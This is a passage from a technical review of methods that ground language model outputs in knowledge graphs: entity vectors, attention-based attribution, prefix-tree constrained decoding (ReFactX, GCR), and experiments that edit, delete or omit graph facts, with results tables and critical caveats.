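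All three papers compare their systems with putting every fact in the prompt, and report that memory limited this method to between 100 and 300 triples. That is only a few thousand tokens, whereas Gemini 1.5 Pro handled far longer prompts in the DataGemma experiments. A more practical alternative is to search the store and put only the best results in the prompt. When Yu and colleagues tested the search step with 10,000 entries, an ordinary vector search ranked 84.2% of the right entries at the top, compared with 87.0% for SR-KI; with 40,000 entries, the figures were 71.1% and 80.3%. SR-KI found more of the right entries, but putting search results in the prompt would keep their exact wording.

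### Entity vectors in the input

Vectors can also go into the model's input, next to the vectors for the words. *ConceptFormer* (Barmettler, Bernstein and Rossetto, 2025) does this with GPT-2, whose smallest version has 0.1 billion weights. When an entity linker finds Albert Einstein in the prompt, for example, ConceptFormer takes up to 100 entities connected to him in Wikidata and compresses them into between 1 and 20 vectors, which it inserts after his name. ConceptFormer is trained on sentences cut off just before the object of a fact. Its weights are adjusted until GPT-2 predicts the missing words, while GPT-2's own weights stay fixed.

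Barmettler and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia sentences about subjects that weren't in the training set. "Top 10" in the table means that every token of the correct object was among the ten most probable tokens at its position.

| Model | Top 1 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 0.1B | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| GPT-2 0.1B, facts as text | 6.6% | 32.4% |
| GPT-2 0.1B, 1 vector | 33.3% | 61.1% |
| GPT-2 0.1B, 15 vectors | 46.7% | 72.5% |
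| LLaMA-2 7B | 39.3% | 73.0% |
| LLaMA-2 7B, facts as text | 55.3% | 90.6% |

A single vector did far better than the text version, which took about 130 tokens on average. But the comparison favours the vectors, because Barmettler and colleagues trained ConceptFormer on sentences of this kind, while GPT-2 had not been trained to use facts given as text. A larger GPT-2 with 0.3 billion weights scored 30.5% with text. Even with 15 vectors, the small model would have written the exact object less than half the time.

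*Aligning Knowledge Graphs and Language Models for Factual Accuracy* (Nishat, Coletta and colleagues, 2025) adds just one vector, the TransE vector of the entity the question is about. A trained layer converts it to the language model's format. The system, ALIGNed-LLM, is meant to distinguish entities with similar names. In an example based on a European central bank's data, a model that had learned company ownership from text confused BetaCorp with Beta Corp Spa, but the version with vectors did not. However, ALIGNed-LLM receives the correct entity along with the question, so it does not have to solve the linking problem.

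Nishat and colleagues compared each model with a version fine-tuned on the same questions and answers but without the vector. These are the percentages of exactly correct answers, without and with it:

| Model | Wikidata | YAGO | Company ownership | Mintaka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 53.9 → 65.2 | 25.3 → 30.1 | 76.6 → 90.1 | 38.9 → 40.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1 → 60.5 | 0.0 → 13.4 | 38.0 → 48.8 | 55.2 → 56.8 |
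| Vicuna 13B | 65.7 → 66.4 | 29.6 → 31.3 | 64.8 → 71.3 | 57.6 → 63.0 |

The vector helped in every case, but the largest gain is doubtful. Mistral got 0% on YAGO without the vector, so its fine-tuning had probably gone wrong, and its low starting score on Wikidata may have the same cause. Many of the ownership questions need only a yes or no, which makes them easier to guess.

A new entity also needs a TransE vector before ALIGNed-LLM can use it. *KoRe* (2026) instead compresses the facts around an entity into a few special tokens, without first training vectors for the graph.

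### Attention as an audit trail

KBLaM does not write a query that a reader could check, so its attention weights are the only record of which facts it used. Wang and colleagues call these weights interpretable and suggest treating the facts with the highest weights as supporting evidence. The right fact usually had the highest weight at the 15th of Llama's 32 layers, when weights were averaged over all the parallel attention calculations ("heads"). Other layers showed no such clear pattern.

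Results from Yu and colleagues suggest caution in using attention weights to tell which facts a model used. With 100 entries, KBLaM gave the correct ID 97.3% of the time, but only 22% of the right entries ranked at the top at the layer they examined, so the model was clearly using facts that this layer's weights did not reveal. It is also unclear which layer to examine. For Llama 3 8B, they found that supplying the right facts mattered most at the 30th layer, not the 15th. SR-KI's answers stayed about as good when they put random wrong facts into the layers before its main one, so a fact can receive attention in those layers without affecting the answer.

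Even in the right layer, a high weight shows only that a fact's vector contributed to the calculation, not that the model wrote the value correctly. The Unocal answer could have had perfect attention weights and still been wrong. In Li and colleagues' film questions, wrong answers tended to have more attention on the relevant triples than correct ones. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2026) uses attention more cautiously. It records the average attention to entities and relations for every layer and head, and uses the whole pattern as a warning sign of errors.

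SR-KI's IDs are easier to read, but the model generates them and can get them wrong. They are also single letters, so in a store of about 20,000 facts, each letter would belong to roughly 770, and even a correct ID wouldn't identify the source. A real system would need unique IDs, which are longer and probably harder to reproduce. *Knowledge Capsules* (2026) keeps the sources outside the vectors, in an index that links each triple to the sentence it came from, so someone who knows which triple the model used can check it.

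*Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) returns to copying for facts that users add, and keeps vector memory for improving predictions in general. The program finds the stored question most similar to the new one, and a small classifier decides whether to trust the stored answer. If the classifier accepts it, each token of the answer gets at least 80% of the probability, so a model that always picks the most probable token reproduces the answer exactly. Each entry also records its source.

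Lu and colleagues stored 200 facts that the models had got wrong. Llama 3.1 8B gave all 200 answers exactly and Mistral 7B gave 199, though the test repeated the questions used to store the facts. The program copied an unrelated answer once in 400 questions about other facts, changing the release year of the film *Call Me by Your Name* from 2017 to "May 11, 2018". Lu and colleagues expect such mistakes to become more likely as the store grows.

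## Restricting the output to facts in the graph

A KBLaM model can change a fact while writing it because every token in its vocabulary is available at each step. In constrained decoding, the model also writes a fact one token at a time, but a program blocks every token that doesn't lead to a fact in the graph. This doesn't change the model's weights, but the program must be able to control the token probabilities, which usually means using an open model.

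### A tree of permitted text

The program first writes each triple as a line of text, splits the line into tokens and stores them in a prefix tree, also called a trie. Facts that start with the same tokens share a branch until they differ. All the facts about the film director Danny Boyle therefore start on one branch, which splits first by relation and then by value. Each path from the root to the end of a branch is one fact.

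At each step, the program follows the text written so far to its place in the tree and reads off the set A of tokens that can come next. The probability of a token t becomes

p_constrained(t) = p(t) / Σ p(t′) if t is in A, and 0 if it isn't

where the sum runs over the tokens in A. Dividing by the sum makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1 without changing their order, so the model still decides which of the permitted tokens to write.

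*ReFactX* (Pozzi, Palmonari and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the question "When was Danny Boyle born?" The model has started a fact with Boyle's name and must now write a relation. Without the restriction it would write "born", but no relation in the graph starts with that word. In the paper's simplified tree, the only permitted tokens are "date", from "date of birth", and "given", from "given name". If, to use invented numbers, "born" has a probability of 0.6, "date" 0.2 and "given" 0.01, then blocking every token except the last two raises "date" to 0.2/0.21, or about 95%, and "given" to about 5%.

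The rest of the fact follows in the same way. The table leaves out the brackets that separate the parts of a fact.

| Text so far | Permitted | Blocked, for example | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danny Boyle | date, given | born | date |
| Danny Boyle date | of | | of |
| Danny Boyle date of | birth | | birth |
| Danny Boyle date of birth | 1 | | 1 |
| Danny Boyle date of birth 1 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Danny Boyle date of birth 19 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
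| Danny Boyle date of birth 195 | 6 | | 6 |

The finished fact gives the date as 1956-10-20. Once the model has written "date of birth", the tree contains only one value, so every remaining token is forced, even if the model would have produced a different year without the tree. The model's only choice was to write "date" rather than "given".

If the graph had no birth date for Boyle, "date" would be blocked too, and the model would have to write his given name or some other fact that doesn't help. KARLA's relation tokens also rule out relations that the graph doesn't have, but a query can still fail, and the failure token then shows that the fact is missing. A prefix tree has no such signal, because once the model starts a fact, it has to finish one from the graph.

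### ReFactX

Pozzi and colleagues built one tree that holds most of Wikidata, about 800 million facts. The prompt instructs the model to plan its answer and to write "Fact:" whenever it needs information. When the program detects this command, it switches the constraint on, then switches it off once the fact is complete. To answer "When was the director of Slumdog Millionaire born?", the model writes a short plan, generates the fact that Boyle is the director, then the fact that gives his date of birth, and finally answers in ordinary text. Two worked examples in the prompt are enough for the model to follow this format without fine-tuning.

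ReFactX needs no separate entity linker because the model writes the entity's name from those in the tree. These names must be distinct, so ReFactX uses the title of the English Wikipedia article or, if there is none, a label with a description, such as "Jane Hajduk (American actress)".

The tree takes up 95 GB, so it stays on disk in an ordinary database. Each row holds the start of a fact and the tokens that can follow it. Beyond a certain depth, one row stores the whole remaining branch, which is usually small enough to load into memory at once. In early experiments the models kept repeating the same fact, so the database also records how many facts each branch contains, and the program blocks a branch once the model has written them all. For example, if Slovakia and Slovenia are the only countries in the tree that use the euro and start with "S", the program blocks "S" at that point after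 the model has written both.

Models that split text into tokens differently need separate trees, but tree size is becoming less of a problem. *FlashTrie* (2026) fits a tree of 800 million keywords into 3.1 GB of graphics memory, although keywords are presumably much shorter than facts.

Writing 4,000 tokens took 303.9 seconds with the constraint and 300.1 without it, an increase of 1.3%. This was a slow setup, with a model of 3 billion weights on an older graphics card. The lookups added about a millisecond per token, which would be a larger share of the total on faster hardware.

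Pozzi and colleagues tested ReFactX on 200 questions from each of three public sets and on 278 questions about company ownership from a central bank's own graph. They compared it with the same models given the same prompt but no constraint, so that the models wrote their "facts" from memory. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B as percentages of all questions, calculated from the paper's accuracy and precision figures:

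| Questions | From memory: right / wrong / no answer | ReFactX: right / wrong / no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mintaka | 82 / 16 / 2 | 56 / 5 / 39 |
| WebQSP | 81 / 18 / 2 | 64 / 11 / 26 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 57 / 36 / 8 | 81 / 6 / 14 |
| Company ownership | 18 / 61 / 21 | 43 / 43 / 14 |

ReFactX gave fewer wrong answers on all four sets. On Mintaka and WebQSP, which ask mostly about well-known things, it also gave far fewer right answers, because it often found no useful fact or ran out of its 1,000 tokens. It did much better on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where questions need several facts. Qwen 2.5 72B improved even more on that set, from 45.0% right to 92.5%. Llama 3.3 70B judged all the answers, including its own, so small differences don't mean much.

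Every fact that ReFactX writes after the command is in the graph, yet half of the answers it gave on company ownership were wrong. It did worst on questions that ask for a count, getting less than 10% right. To count the films Boyle directed, the model would have to retrieve every relevant fact, determine when it had them all and count them in ordinary text. The order of a triple also matters, because a fact that starts with a film's name is hard to find from the director's name. For the ownership graph, Pozzi and colleagues added a reversed copy of the facts.

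### Decoding on Graphs

ReFactX lets the model retrieve any fact at any time. *Decoding on Graphs* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) requires the facts to form a connected chain. Each triple must exist in the graph and contain an entity from the question or from an earlier triple.

The tree therefore changes as the model writes. For a question about the film *Blue Hawaii*, the tree starts with only the triples that contain the film. After writing the title, the model can choose the relation for the film's actors or the one for its filming locations. If it writes that the filming location is Hawaii, the program adds all the triples about Hawaii to the tree. Between triples, the model comments on them in ordinary text, which it also uses for the final answer.

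The prompt also contains the whole graph for the question, which averages about 65 to 120 triples depending on the question set. The model therefore has the same facts to read with the constraint on or off, so comparing the two isolates the constraint's effect. Across three models with 7 to 9 billion weights and three question sets, the constraint raised accuracy by 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 72.1% to 75.6% on Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), a set of questions that often need several steps.

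2WikiMultiHopQA provides reference chains for many of its questions, so Li and colleagues could also check the triples. The table covers questions that need more than two steps. A triple is invalid if it isn't in the graph or doesn't connect to the chain. The match score (F1) combines the share of the model's triples that are in the reference chain with the share of the reference chain that the model wrote.

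| Model | Invalid triples, no constraint | Invalid triples, constraint | Match, no constraint | Match, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.7% | 0% | 66.8% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.3% | 0% | 68.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.8% | 0% | 66.2% | 74.6% |

Llama and Qwen wrote much better chains with the constraint. Gemma's chains hardly improved, so the model apparently replaced most of its invalid triples with valid ones that didn't belong in the chain either.

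Which facts go into the graph can matter more than restricting the output to them. When Li and colleagues used a trained search program to select a smaller graph for each CWQ question, Llama's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 84.7%. The same program slightly lowered scores on WebQSP.

All these scores exclude questions whose answer was missing from the graph, which reduced the CWQ test set from 3,531 questions to 2,617. Gemma 2 9B extracted the graphs for 2WikiMultiHopQA from text, so even a valid triple could be a misreading of the original passage. Li and colleagues give no timings but report that their method is slower in practice than ordinary decoding, because the tree needs updating after every triple.

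### Graph-constrained reasoning

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) constrains a whole path at once. Its system, GCR, collects every path of up to two steps that starts from an entity in the question and stores them in a prefix tree. A language model fine-tuned for the task then writes ten paths from the tree and adds a suggested answer to each in ordinary text. A second, general-purpose model reads the paths and suggestions and gives the final answer.

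When asked "Who is Niall Ferguson's wife?", the constrained model wrote a path from Ferguson to his son Thomas, and from Thomas to his other parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, and both triples are in the graph. Without the constraint, the model invented a child and a parent and named the wrong woman. However, the constrained model's path shows only that Ferguson and Hirsi Ali have a child together, not that they are married.

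GCR found at least one correct answer for 92.6% of WebQSP questions and 72.7% of CWQ questions when a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B wrote the paths and ChatGPT gave the answers. ChatGPT alone did so for 59.3% and 34.7%. GCR took 3.6 seconds per WebQSP question, compared with 2.6 seconds for an earlier system called Reasoning on Graphs (RoG) and 16.1 seconds for one that explores the graph through repeated prompts. Building the tree takes about 0.3 seconds if it hasn't been built in advance.

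Those accuracy figures should be read with some caution. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) reports that only 52% of the WebQSP answers and 49% of the CWQ answers were correct in manually checked samples. A system trained on questions from the same source can learn to reproduce the errors in the answers.

GCR did less well in an independent test. In *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs*, Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus (2025) built a new set of Wikidata questions, each with the exact triples needed to answer it. GPT-5-mini gave the final answer for every system. Alone, it found a correct answer for 31.4% of the questions. It reached 56.6% with GCR's paths and 67.5% with paths from RoG, which first predicts a sequence of relations freely and then looks for matching paths in the graph.

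On average, only 27% of the triples GCR supplied were needed, and it found 41% of the needed ones. The two-step limit lowered GCR's scores on questions that need more steps, but GCR also did worse than RoG on some questions that need only two. The constraint did help with relations that weren't in the training questions, where GCR's scores fell much less than RoG's.

### What the constraint guarantees

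The constraint guarantees that every triple in the constrained text exists in the graph used to build the tree. If the graph contains a false fact, the model can copy it, and must do so if no other value is available.

A triple in the graph may still not answer the question. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represented, GCR followed a valid path about her government position and answered "Queensland", but the expected answer was South Brisbane.

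In Luo and colleagues' tests, GCR found a correct answer for only 28% of WebQSP questions when Llama 3.1 8B wrote the constrained paths without fine-tuning. That is less than half of what ChatGPT scored with no paths, so valid but irrelevant facts seem to have misled GCR. Fine-tuning Llama raised the score to 93%, and even a fine-tuned model with 0.5 billion weights reached 87%.

A valid path can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. One of Cattaneo and colleagues' questions is about the canonisation status of Gregory the Illuminator's grandchild. The correct path goes from Gregory to his child, then to the grandchild, then to "saint". But Gregory is a saint too, so a single triple about him leads to the same answer. GCR is trained on the shortest paths between question and answer, which encourages such shortcuts. When Cattaneo and colleagues trained three other systems on the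 exact paths instead of the shortest ones, the systems' scores rose by 3 to 6 points.

The final answer may not follow from the facts, because the model writes it without the constraint. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) discusses a similar problem in systems that explore a graph step by step. A model asked for American directors who have worked with winners of the Best Actor Oscar may find Tom Hooper through valid facts and then wrongly assume from memory that he is American. The paper's system also checks the director's nationality in the graph.

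### Removing the constraint from GCR

Luo and colleagues also tested GCR without the constraint. For the questions it still answered correctly, they measured how often the accompanying path existed in the graph. That share is 100% by design with the constraint, but on CWQ it fell to 48.1% without it, while the proportion of questions answered correctly hardly changed. On WebQSP both measures fell considerably, though the paper shows the figures only in a plot.

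In one of their examples, the unconstrained model was asked where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. It wrote a path giving his birthplace as Tampa, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama", so the answer evidently didn't come from the path. A survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era*, cites the CWQ result as evidence that the validity of a path and the correctness of an answer are different properties.

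The constraint is GCR's only access to the graph, because the prompt for the model that writes the paths contains just the question and its entities. Without the constraint, the model has to produce both paths and answers from its weights, yet it did about as well that way on CWQ. Its fine-tuning had included more than 180,000 examples built from CWQ training questions, so it had probably memorised much of the relevant part of the graph. The effect was stronger in ReFactX's tests on Mintaka and WebQSP, where Llama 3.3 70B gave more correct answers from memory than from the graph. In the equivalent test of Decoding on Graphs, the facts stayed in the prompt when the constraint was removed, so its gains of up to 3.4 points are a better estimate of how much the constraint itself adds to accuracy.

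The two-step limit may also have reduced the benefit on CWQ. According to *Constrained Decoding* (2026), accuracy falls to zero if a constraint excludes every correct line of reasoning and is perfect if it permits only correct ones. GCR's tree is between these extremes. It blocks invented facts, but it can also block the path to the answer when a question needs three or more steps.

Some of the other 51.9% of the paths may have been true. A path counts as invalid if even one of its triples isn't in the graph, and *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* (2026) points out that a path may be missing only because the graph is incomplete.

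On CWQ, the main benefit of the constraint is that readers can look up every step of a path in the graph. Without it, about half the correct answers would come with a path that isn't there. But this measure covers only correct answers. For a wrong answer like "Queensland", a valid path could make the mistake look better supported than it is.

A constraint affects accuracy more directly when it applies to the answer itself. *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (2026) tested models that had to choose a label from a long fixed list, with and without a prefix tree that restricted them to the permitted labels. The constrained versions had the highest accuracy in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. Without the tree, at least 95% of the answers were on the list in only 8 of the 24 combinations. In that task an answer that isn't on the list is always wrong, whereas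 GCR can write an invalid path and still give the right answer.

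## What happens when the graph is changed, incomplete or wrong

Changing a fact in the graph helps test whether a model takes its answers from the graph or from its weights. A model that uses the graph should give the new value without further training, while one that relies on its weights should keep giving the old value. When the graph is unchanged, a correct answer could come from either source, as the tests of GCR without its constraint showed.

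### Edits to single facts

In the first such test, Ahn and colleagues changed the stored birthplace of the actress Louise Allbritton from "Oklahoma" to "Chicago". The Neural Knowledge Language Model, which had copied "Oklahoma" before the change, wrote the same text with "Chicago" instead. In 2019, Logan and colleagues tested the Knowledge Graph Language Model by changing Barack Obama's date of birth from 4 August 1961 to 21 March 2013. The model's top three tokens after "Barack Obama was born on" changed from "August", "4" and "1961" to "March", "21" and "2013".

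These are single examples, and neither group reported how often an edit took effect. An edit should take effect about as often as the model picks the right fact. The Knowledge Graph Language Model gives all dates the same vector, so a new date can't influence which fact it picks. In the sentence-completion test, the model got the first token of a birth date right 65% of the time when given the correct entry, so perhaps a third of edited birth dates would not have appeared in the text.

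The edits also didn't change related facts. Neither model checks whether facts are consistent, for example that somebody born in 2013 can't have become president in 2009. A person who corrects a date therefore also has to correct any facts that depend on it. With KARLA, that includes the short descriptions. If somebody changed Giuseppe Tornatore's occupation but not his description, the model would still read "Italian film director" before generating any text.

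### Replacing everything about an entity

Crespin and colleagues ran a much larger test called Counterfactual YAGO. They picked 400 entities from four levels of popularity on Wikipedia and gave each one all the facts of another entity of the same type. Paris might get London's population, area and location. Moving the facts as a set keeps them consistent with each other, so the population still fits the area. They then asked 1,072 questions about 52 relations and counted an answer as correct if it matched the altered graph.

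KARLA got 96.1% right with no further training. A Qwen model of the same size, 4 billion weights, got 87.3% when the altered facts were in its prompt. Crespin and colleagues also tried to teach models the new facts by fine-tuning, which took hundreds of training steps even though the training questions covered the same facts as the test. The difference between KARLA and the prompt method depended heavily on how well known the entity was:

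| Popularity of the entity | KARLA | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 97.3% | 89.1% |
| Second quarter | 95.9% | 93.2% |
| Third quarter | 95.6% | 92.3% |
| Highest quarter | 95.6% | 77.8% |

A model with the facts in its prompt still chooses each word from a single probability distribution, which depends on both the prompt and the weights. Suppose the prompt adds 4 to the new value's score. For an obscure entity, the weights might add 2 to the old value's score, and the softmax would then give the new value 88% of the two values' combined probability. For a famous entity, the weights might add 5 to the old value's score, and the new value's share would drop to 27%. In KARLA, the weights affect only the query, and the program inserts whatever the graph contains.

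The lower score for the least popular entities doesn't fit this explanation, because the model should know the least about them. With roughly 270 questions in each group, a difference of 4 points could be due to chance. The drop of more than 14 points for the most popular entities is far too large to be due to chance.

In one example, Bulgaria has all of Slovakia's facts, and the prompt gives Bulgaria's date of creation as 1 January 1993. The model wrote "1 January 1946", which is neither the stored date nor a correct one for Bulgaria. It also gave "Bulgarians" as the demonym, the word for a country's people. Crespin and colleagues present this answer as memory overriding the prompt, but the stored value was "Slūfākiyyūn", a romanised Arabic word for Slovaks. The demonym is less convincing evidence than the date because a model could reasonably avoid that word in an English sentence.

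The test favours KARLA in one respect, because a question such as "What is the population number of Bulgaria?" practically names the relation. Crespin and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompt method's score depends on their wording of the prompt. Still, inserting the value clearly works better than combining it with the model's own prediction. Verga and colleagues' 2020 model combines the two, and when they put false answers in its store, it gave those answers only 30% of the time.

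### Switching the store off

An edit tests whether the stored value reaches the text. To test what the weights can supply alone, Zhao and colleagues switched the store off for their LMLMs, and Feldman and colleagues did the same for Co-LMLM. The table covers the LMLM with 382 million weights and the Wikipedia version of Co-LMLM with 360 million, and compares each with an ordinary model trained on the same text. All scores are percentages.

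| Model and test | Ordinary model | Store off | Store on |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMLM, FActScore | 14.0 | 12.8 | 31.9 |
| LMLM, T-REx | 52.0 | 38.5 | 58.1 |
| Co-LMLM, FActScore | 10.0 | 18.7 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, T-REx | 46.3 | 27.4 | 47.4 |
| Co-LMLM, TriviaQA | 7.5 | 6.0 | 31.4 |
| Co-LMLM, PopQA | 16.2 | 13.5 | 46.5 |

With the store off, both models did worse than ordinary models on every test except Co-LMLM's biography test. The LMLM still completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements, but many of those statements are easy to guess. A statement about somebody's occupation, for example, has only a few likely endings.

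Without the store, Co-LMLM kept more than a third of its advantage on biographies (8.7 of 24.2 points). Feldman and colleagues don't explain this. Co-LMLM may have written vaguer claims, which are easier to support. On TriviaQA and PopQA, where vagueness doesn't help, it did slightly worse than the ordinary model.

These scores don't measure exactly what the weights contain. Feldman and colleagues switched off retrieval by making the lookup markers almost impossible to write. Because training had taught the model to write a marker wherever a fact belongs, some of the lost accuracy may come from disrupting this learned behavior. A model can also fail to recall a fact that its weights contain, as Calderon and colleagues found with much larger models.

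KARLA is different because the Qwen model it starts from already contains many facts. When every query failed, the PopQA score of its 0.6-billion-weight version fell from 78.6% to 17.7%, close to the original model's 16.4%. On the synthetic YAGO paragraphs, average perplexity across the four model sizes rose from 5.89 to 7.40. Models fine-tuned on the same paragraphs without queries averaged 7.03, so the text was slightly harder to predict overall with failed queries than with none.

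### Deleting facts

People sometimes want to remove a fact from a model, for example because it is private. With an ordinary model, this takes more training, which can damage the model's other knowledge. With an LMLM, deleting the entry from the database should be enough.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The model must forget 5% of the material and keep the rest. It passes if a statistical test comparing it with a model that never learned the 5% gives a p-value above 0.05. After the deletion, the model passed without losing any of its other abilities. They also tried negative preference optimisation, which trains a model away from the unwanted answers, but this reduced its general performance. Feldman and colleagues got the same result with Co-LMLM.

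A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test didn't detect a difference. Zhao and colleagues taught lookups to an existing Llama model with 1 billion weights instead of using one of their own pretrained LMLMs, and assumed that the database contained everything in TOFU. TOFU describes invented authors, so no other document mentions them. A real person's employer might appear in hundreds of documents, each worded differently.

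In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested the effect of deleting individual facts. They asked the LMLM with 382 million weights about each fact with its entry present, with the entry deleted, and with the entry deleted and retrieval switched off. Each deletion removed the triple and every version of it that used an alias. They used the original LMLM database and small ones they built about countries, politicians and sports, some of which were designed to make deletion harder. The percentages before deletion are approximate.

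| Database | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original LMLM database | 46% | 0.7% |
| Each fact stored once | 33% | 3.7% |
| Facts stored only under aliases | 33% | 6.2% |
| Added facts with similar wording but another value | 46% | 7.2% |
| Added facts with other wording but the same value | 33% | 13.6% |

In the last row, the model kept about two-fifths of its original accuracy after the deletion. Almost all the answers that remained correct came from other entries. With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 tests (about 13). After (United States, Capital, Washington, D.C.) was deleted, for example, the search returned (Government of United States, Seat of Government, Washington, D.C.), which was still in the database. In another case, the search returned the largest city, so the model named New York City as the capital.

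The audit's settings probably affected these results. When no entry reached the usual similarity cut-off of 0.6, the database returned the closest one anyway. With the cut-off applied, it would have returned "unknown", which would presumably have removed some of the surviving answers, along with errors like New York City.

### Whether the facts have left the weights

The 0.11% may overstate how well masking keeps facts out of the weights, because it may partly reflect how the model behaves after a failed lookup. In Raeesi and Roed's example of a leaked fact, the lookup returns "unknown" when retrieval is off. The model has learned to copy what a lookup returns, so it may write "unknown" even if its weights contain the answer. T-REx, where the same LMLM got 38.5% without its database, does not insert "unknown" before the model answers.

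Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the model. Masking doesn't cover facts that the annotating model missed, and that model is likely to miss at least one mention of a frequently repeated fact. Co-LMLM's training questions can also leak facts. For example, the question of what position the scientist Arun Kumar Sharma held before becoming a reader reveals that he later became one. Feldman and colleagues found about 16 leaks of this kind in 790 annotations, which is 8.5% of the 189 annotation errors they examined.

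The results suggest that these small models rarely state a deleted fact, but they don't rule out that someone could extract one. The audit covers a single model of 382 million weights, and a larger model trained on more text would have more room to store facts that the annotations missed.

KARLA can still write a fact after it has been deleted from the graph. When the query fails, the model falls back on Qwen's original weights and will probably write the deleted fact anyway if it is about a famous person. To keep the fact out of the text, the system would have to stop after a failed query.

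### Three responses to a missing fact

The model also wrote that Louise Allbritton had died in Oklahoma, but she died in Mexico. Freebase had no place of death for her, and Ahn and colleagues suggest that the model searched for a fact about a location and found her birthplace. When they changed the birthplace to Chicago, all the other words stayed the same, so the model presumably gave Chicago as her place of death too.

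Copying the nearest available fact is the worst of the three responses to a gap, because the reader gets a real entry from the graph in a sentence it doesn't support. An LMLM can make the same mistake when it accepts a similar triple. The mistake is also hard to avoid completely. When Feldman and colleagues forced Co-LMLM to look something up before every PopQA answer, 101 wrong answers became right, but 63 right answers became wrong.

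The second response is to fall back on memory, as KARLA does, and the third is to leave the fact out. Which of these is better depends on how good the memory is. Let m be the probability that the model remembers the fact correctly, and let c be the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. Falling back is better on average if

m > c · (1 − m), which is the same as m > c / (1 + c)

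When the graph lacks a fact, answering from memory is worthwhile only if memory is right more than half the time, assuming a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 80%. KARLA's models got between 17.7% and 27.2% of PopQA's questions right with an empty graph, so they should leave out missing facts about obscure subjects. Llama 3.3 70B got 82% of Mintaka's questions right from memory, and ReFactX left 39% of them unanswered, so answering those from memory could make sense. However, facts missing from a graph are probably harder to remember than average.

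To leave out a fact that the graph lacks, a system must first detect the gap. With KARLA, a program could stop the sentence at the failure token, but a prefix tree gives no such signal.

### Deleting triples on purpose

Several studies from 2026 measure how missing facts affect question answering. They show which gaps matter most, although they don't test copying models. *MissDiag* (2026) deleted triples in different patterns and measured the fall in F1, a score that combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it gives. At a deletion rate of 0.3, random deletion lowered F1 by 5.4 to 11.1 points across four models, while deleting facts next to the answer lowered it by 13.3 to 21.3 points. The two other patterns lowered F1 less than random deletion did.

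Deleting facts next to the answer had the largest effect on questions with several answers, lowering their score on average by 30.2 points from 54.5, more than half. Questions with one answer lost 14.4 points from 90.8, or about a sixth. Questions with few supporting facts lost 26.7 points, while those with many lost only 7.4, as a larger graph often offers another way to reach or guess the answer. A model that queries a single triple has no other way to get the fact if that triple is deleted.

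The amount of a graph that is missing is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls. *Explore-over-Graph* (2026) tested versions of a graph at two levels of incompleteness, labelled 40% and 80%, and accuracy did not fall steadily between them. The paper suggests that the loss depends on which triples are missing and which other paths remain.

Its system fills gaps by link prediction, which guesses missing triples from vectors much as TransE does. Removing this step lowered accuracy, even with the complete graph. But predicted triples can be wrong; TransE, for example, ranked Atlanta second among possible birthplaces for Lil Wayne. If a copying model used predicted triples, the system would have to label them so that readers could tell them from stored facts.

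*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) deletes triples needed for an answer and has several systems fill the gaps. It then checks separately whether each new triple matches a deleted one and whether a source passage supports it. A system can guess a triple correctly even when no passage confirms it, but a reader needs the passage to check the fact.

### Outdated and mistaken entries

YAGO's entry for Slovakia, whose facts Crespin and colleagues transferred to Bulgaria, contains outdated and wrong information. It names Eduard Heger as the country's leader, though he stopped being prime minister in 2023. It also lists Poprad, a Slovak town, as a neighbour of the country, and places Slovakia in the First Czechoslovak Republic, which ended in 1938. One entry isn't enough to estimate how often YAGO is wrong, but KARLA would copy all of these errors if asked, and Counterfactual YAGO counts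 "Eduard Heger" as a correct answer because it measures agreement with the graph.

YAGO has 109 million facts about 49 million entities, an average of 2.2 facts per entity. Famous people and places have far more, so a great many entities must have only one or two. KARLA can query 99 relations, so most possible queries about a little-known entity will fail. Some should fail because the relation doesn't apply to the entity, such as date of birth for a river.

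Databases built automatically from text have other problems. In the check of Co-LMLM's annotations, 89.1% of the marked phrases were real facts that the annotating model hadn't already marked. Between 4% and 5% of all annotations had the wrong boundaries, so the stored value would be missing words or include extra ones.

The LMLM database also returned contradictory facts about the footballer Ko Itakura. It gave 17 June 2019 as the date of his international debut and Uruguay as the opponent, but Japan played Chile that day and Uruguay three days later. One of the entries may be wrong, or the search may have returned a fact about a different match. Either way, the answer can be traced, which is an advantage over a mistake in the model's weights, but someone has to notice the contradiction first.

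A value can also mislead because the graph leaves out its conditions. Wikidata can attach details called qualifiers to a fact, such as the dates when somebody held an office. A plain triple omits these, so "leader: Eduard Heger" reads as though it were still true. *Don't Worry About Quality* (2026) damages graphs by dropping qualifiers while keeping the main relation. It leaves the source passages in place, so a system that reads them can still find the missing dates, while a model that copies values from triples can't.

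### Relations with several values

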